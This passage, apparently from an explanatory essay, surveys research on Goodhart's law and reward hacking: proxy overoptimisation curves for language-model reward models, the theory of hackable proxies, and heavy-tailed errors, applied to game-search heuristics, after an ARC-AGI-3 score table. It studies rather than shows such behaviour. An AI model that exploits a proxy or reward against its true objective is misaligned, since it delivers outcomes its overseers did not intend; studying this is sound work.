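| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The two figures for GPT-6 Astra come from different ways of connecting the model to the game. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the system condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best standard result. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes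 that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two set-ups. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores without naming the set-up, so the table reliably shows progress but not the exact gaps between models.

The set-up cannot explain all of the improvement, because Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard set-up in which Sol had scored 7.8% two months earlier. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average, so it was not simply trying moves until something worked. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plan. The games gave no points along the way, so Astra had to work out what counted as winning from when levels ended.

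## 2018 to 2026: mathematical results on optimising a proxy

CoastRunners and Cluneplayer's lost final show that optimising a proxy can go wrong, but single cases don't show when to expect it. After Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law in 2018, other researchers proved general results and measured how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Most had language models or robots in mind. Their results apply to a game evaluation only where it meets their assumptions.

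### Trading material for mobility

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world in which people value several attributes, but resources are limited, so giving up a little of one attribute always allows more of another. An agent maximises a proxy that increases with some of these attributes and ignores the rest. If the optimisation converges, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent can trade any remaining amount of it for more of an attribute the proxy includes.

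Suppose an evaluation counts a program's mobility advantage, m, but not its material, a. The program's real prospects are m + a, on an arbitrary scale. Neither m nor a can fall below zero, and the program can reach only positions where m² + a² is at most 100.

| Stage | Mobility m | Material a | Real prospects m + a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| After gaining moves at no cost | 8 | 6 | 14 |
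| After giving up some material | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The program improves its position while it can gain extra moves without losing material. It then gives up more and more material for each further move and ends up worse off than at the start. From a weaker start, with 4 each of moves and material, the same program would improve from 8 to 10, so driving an ignored feature to its minimum is not always harmful overall.

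The assumption that a trade is always available roughly fits checkers with compulsory captures, where Cluneplayer could restrict its opponent by giving away pieces. It fits chess less well if the evaluation counts a player's own moves, because those moves come from the player's pieces.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any chosen level. The theorem requires that any large enough change to the world be impossible or undesirable, and that some ignored attribute be able to fall far enough. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the first condition rules out any objective with a worst possible value. Game payoffs have one, usually 0 or −1, so the theorem does not apply to them.

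Neth proposes a condition that can apply to games. Some feature that the proxy ignores must be above its minimum now, and every reachable state where it is at its minimum must be worse than the current one. A chess player with equal material meets this condition, since a bare king cannot win, but a player of give-away checkers does not, since losing every piece wins the game. The result covers only where optimisation ends, not how soon the damage begins.

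Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the proxy during optimisation can avoid the problem. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes whose improvement would add most to the true objective for the resources it uses. Separate weights for the opening and the endgame are a crude version of this. Neth objects that choosing the attributes requires knowing how much each contributes to the true objective, and the proxy was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

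### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, possibly at random. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. With J for the true reward a policy earns on average and J′ for the proxy, this means that some policies π and π′ satisfy

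J(π) < J(π′) and J′(π) > J′(π′).

The definition allows ties, so a proxy that rates every policy the same is unhackable but useless. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, the only other unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Adding a potential-based bonus to the true reward preserves this ranking because the bonus adds the same total to every policy. A material count will almost never rank every policy as the true reward does.

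To see why random choices matter so much, suppose a program can use one of three strategies, and the proxy is its average material lead at the end of the game.

| Strategy | Chance of winning | Average material lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 |
| B | 50% | 5 |
| C | 10% | 0 |
| A in 60% of games, C in 40% | 58% | 3 |

Among the three pure strategies, the proxy does not distinguish A from B, but it never reverses an order. The mixture wins more often than B but has a smaller lead, so the proxy wrongly ranks B above it. Mixing policies creates intermediate policies, and any disagreement between the proxy and the true objective then reverses the order of some pair. The theorem still holds if only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones.

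Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. A minimax program that always plays its highest-scoring move chooses from such a set, so the impossibility result does not apply to it directly. But the proof that such proxies exist does not help a general game player find one during the start clock.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, because a program may never encounter the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for material or mobility but does not show how often either will fail.

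*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the more specific mistake of rewarding something that is useful only as a means. In its main example, a proxy that gives even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the agent stay at that goal instead of going on to the final one. A program that earned points every turn for holding material could likewise gain by delaying its win. An ordinary evaluation function avoids this problem because it uses material only once, to estimate the value of the position where the search stops.

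### Measured curves of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a proxy is optimised harder. They used reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models and scored those answers with the large one.

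In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved from the original policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With d for its square root, the true reward followed these curves:

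best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 60,000 answers this is 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0, so d is 3.16. The next table uses made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Candidates n | KL divergence | Distance d | True reward |
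|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward peaks at d = α/2β, here at about 147 candidates, and returns to zero at twice that distance, at about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted afterwards would be. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted win rates for methods that train without a separate reward model.

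The curves show averages over many questions. One was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Given 10 candidate answers, the small model picked "A sponge", which the large model scored at 0.48. Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the large model's score, used as the "true" reward in these experiments, was evidently a proxy too.

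Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. This suggests that better features or more practice games would delay the peak for an evaluation function, although the experiments did not involve games.

Random error alone does not explain the decline. If the true value X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, a candidate that scores s above average is truly better than average by

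s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is real, and a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. (The earlier program that fell from 58% to 52% had normal errors but did not meet this condition, because its evaluation was exact for the best move and noisy for the others.)

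### Why the true reward turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the law geometrically. They represent each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible points form a shape with flat sides, and the true reward and the proxy each increase steadily in one direction across it.

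If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches one of the flat sides and has to turn. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the side, but this may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further side it reaches. A decline is less likely when the angle is smaller.

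In a game, the sides represent what the rules and the opponent allow. A chess program may first gain mobility by developing its pieces, which also helps it win. Once the pieces are all on good squares, it can gain more mobility only in ways that may weaken its position, such as exposing its king. The comparison is loose because the model treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of reward functions and small artificial environments, some of which were decision trees. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy grew stronger. This figure depends on their mix of environments and includes very small declines. The effect was slightly weaker for agents that gave less weight to later rewards.

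They also derive a rule for stopping early. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the program should stop when

proxy gained / distance moved < sin θ × the proxy's steepest possible rate of gain.

With an angle of 30 degrees, the rule stops when progress on the proxy falls below half the steepest rate. With 60 degrees, it stops when progress falls below 87% of that rate, which usually happens earlier. In every experiment the rule prevented a decline, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In the decision trees it lost about 20%.

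A general game player would struggle to apply this rule because it does not know the angle. It could estimate the angle from playouts, but the estimate would only reflect how the heuristic relates to winning when both sides play badly. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rare but very large errors

With normal errors, the true value of the best-looking candidate keeps rising. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how common extreme errors are. They also treat the proxy as the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, and the true value has a much lighter tail, then candidates selected for a high enough score are on average no better than ordinary ones. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the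 expected true value rises without limit as the required score rises.

A chess evaluation based on material may be wrong by a pawn or two in most positions but completely wrong when the opponent has a forced mate. Suppose the true values of a program's candidate moves follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the evaluation is exact for 999 moves in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by an enormous amount, which varies from move to move and is independent of the move's true value.

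| Candidates compared | Chance of at least one huge error | Average true value of the chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 candidates, the program does no better than choosing at random, although its evaluation is perfect 99.9% of the time. A test on ordinary positions could easily miss the problem.

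Kwa and colleagues also show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy penalised for its KL divergence from the original can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying close to the original and becoming no better at the true objective. They recommend light-tailed or bounded rewards to prevent this. But squeezing scores into a fixed range, such as 1 to 99, does not help a minimax program, which uses only the order of the scores. It can help a program that averages its scores, as Monte Carlo tree search does, because one huge error has less influence on the average.

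The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Their positive results require errors to be independent of true value, but they caution that this is probably not the case in practice. In games, for example, sacrifices may be among the best moves and also among those that a material count misjudges most.

### Search guided by learned evaluators

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four ways the true reward can change as optimisation of a proxy grows stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount, which does no harm because it still ranks the options correctly. The harm from an inaccurate proxy depends on whether its errors favour the options that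 optimisation selects.

Other studies used search to solve mathematics problems. A language model proposes steps, and a learned verifier scores partial solutions, much as an evaluation function scores unfinished positions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one such search started more than 20% ahead of sampling complete solutions but was about 5% behind with 32 samples. The search still improved with more samples, but more slowly, so it lost its advantage without its own results getting worse.

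*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions at each step. As its budget grew, beam search remained competitive on problems from the verifier's own domain but got worse on two sets from outside it. In one version, the decline began at a budget setting of about 3 on one set and 5 on the other, though the exact turning points are uncertain because the tests used only 100 problems from each set. The pattern suggests that the two kinds of failure interact. A heuristic that transfers imperfectly to a new game may still help a shallow search, while a deeper search exploits its errors sooner than it would in a familiar game.

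One remedy is to discount high scores for unfamiliar options. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that differ from the reward model's usual inputs. The performance of ordinary best-of-n selection rose and then fell as n increased, while the version with the penalty kept improving.

Restricting a search to guard against a proxy's errors can also do more harm than the errors. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) studied drafting, the stage of some team video games in which players choose their characters. A program searched through possible teams using a learned estimate of each team's chance of winning. When the researchers replaced the estimate with the true values and kept everything else fixed, the search's results improved by 1.6 percentage points on average and by up to 6 in some simulated worlds. These gains measure the loss caused by the estimate's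 errors. A limit that kept the program's choices closer to its data lowered results by 2.7 points, more than the average loss from the errors.

In a related test, the program's estimates of its chances were 0.6 points too low on average, with a margin of error that included zero, although the optimizer's curse would lead one to expect overestimates. A program can therefore miss good moves because of errors in its evaluation even if its predicted win rate matches its actual one.

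Search can also change what an evaluator must estimate. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined why adding search made the learning agent MR.Q perform worse. It proposed that the agent learned its values from moves chosen by the search but then used them to judge moves chosen by a separate policy.

### What a game search can check

Searching deeper and considering more candidates both increase optimisation pressure, because each lets a program find positions with higher scores. But we can't infer the effect of depth from the curves for language models, because in a game search the opponent chooses some of the moves and neighbouring positions share many of their errors. A chess search five moves deep, with 30 moves per turn, reaches about 24 million positions. For the same reasons, it means little that best-of-n lost its whole gain at that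 number of candidates in the example with made-up coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that even best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ too much for KL divergence to measure optimisation pressure across both.

Games also differ from most language tasks in that a search can reach terminal payoffs and use them instead of its estimates. Best-of-n selection scores complete answers with a reward model but does not check those scores.

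*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives a small example. In a one-player game, moving left ends the game with a payoff of 1. Moving right leads to an unfinished position, which the program initially values at 0. From there, the game ends with a payoff of either −3 or 2. Using only the initial estimate, the program would go left. If it searches one step further, it finds the payoff of 2 and goes right. It would still go left if it averaged the two endings, because their average is −0.5.

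Access to payoffs can delay a Goodhart failure without removing it. In the example with rare errors, suppose the search reaches a payoff that exposes nine out of ten of the huge errors. With 1,000 candidates, this raises the average true value of the chosen move from 1.19 to 2.93. With 10,000 candidates, it raises the average from zero to 1.42, so the chosen move is still worse on average than with 1,000.

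The benefit depends on how close the end of the game is. A search in chess can find a checkmate a few moves away, but a search in the opening of Othello reaches no payoffs. Deeper search gives the program both more chances to exploit errors in its heuristic and more information to correct them.

### Goodhart's law or prediction error?

It is debatable whether the failure of a familiar heuristic in an unseen game counts as a Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimisation causes, which is an argument against counting it. But they also compare the extremal variant to out-of-sample prediction, where a model is applied to cases unlike its data, which is an argument for counting it.

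The argument for calling the failure a prediction error is that the heuristic is wrong before anyone optimises it. In Nothello, the player with more discs at the end loses even if both players move at random, so a program that assumes that having more discs wins is wrong about the game. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports this view by counting a result as reward hacking only if the proxy correlated with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising the proxy then produced a lower true reward than that policy. A heuristic with the wrong sign in the new game never had the required correlation there.

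The argument for using Goodhart's name rests on how the heuristic was originally chosen. Programmers chose material because it did well in chess, checkers and similar games, and they treated success in that limited sample as a proxy for usefulness in all games. Gao and colleagues similarly describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy. Neth adds that the true value may fall as soon as optimisation starts, without improving first.

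The second argument is sound, but it concerns the programmer's choice of heuristic rather than the program's play. The narrower use is more helpful for understanding a lost match because a heuristic with the wrong sign and a search that exploits rare errors need different remedies. Relearning the sign addresses the first problem and weakening the search addresses the second, but neither remedy works for both.

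### Varying only the pressure

An experiment can separate the two explanations by fixing the game, the heuristic and the opponent, and varying only the optimisation pressure. The simplest version draws n legal moves at random and plays the one with the highest heuristic score. With n = 1 the program plays at random, and increasing n gives the heuristic more influence without deepening the search. If performance falls as n increases, neither a deeper search nor the payoffs it reaches can be responsible. A second version varies search depth.

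| True win rate as pressure increases from random play | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls throughout | Transfer failure |
| Rises, then falls | Goodhart failure |
| Falls, then rises | The heuristic misleads a weak search, and a stronger one corrects it |
| Rises throughout | No failure at the strengths tested |

An immediate fall may still be a Goodhart failure. In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, a feature can predict the winner when nobody tries to increase it but fail as soon as a program does. The experimenter should therefore also record random games and check whether the feature predicts their winners. If it does, the fall is a Goodhart failure.

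In a game small enough to solve, the experimenter can also replace the heuristic's scores with exact values, as the drafting study did. The difference between the two results shows how much the heuristic's errors reduce the win rate at each depth.

Nau's P-game with five choices per turn comes close to this design, although he measured correct choices instead of wins. Counting squares helped a shallow search, lost most of its value under deeper search, and became unnecessary once the search reached the end of the game.

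Results from real games are less clear. In Othello, the evaluation in Guided UCT stopped helping when the program had more time, but its opponent had more time too. A better test would keep the opponent's time fixed and play many more games, since reliably detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 games at each setting. The experimenter should also replay the best setting with fresh games to avoid the optimizer's curse.
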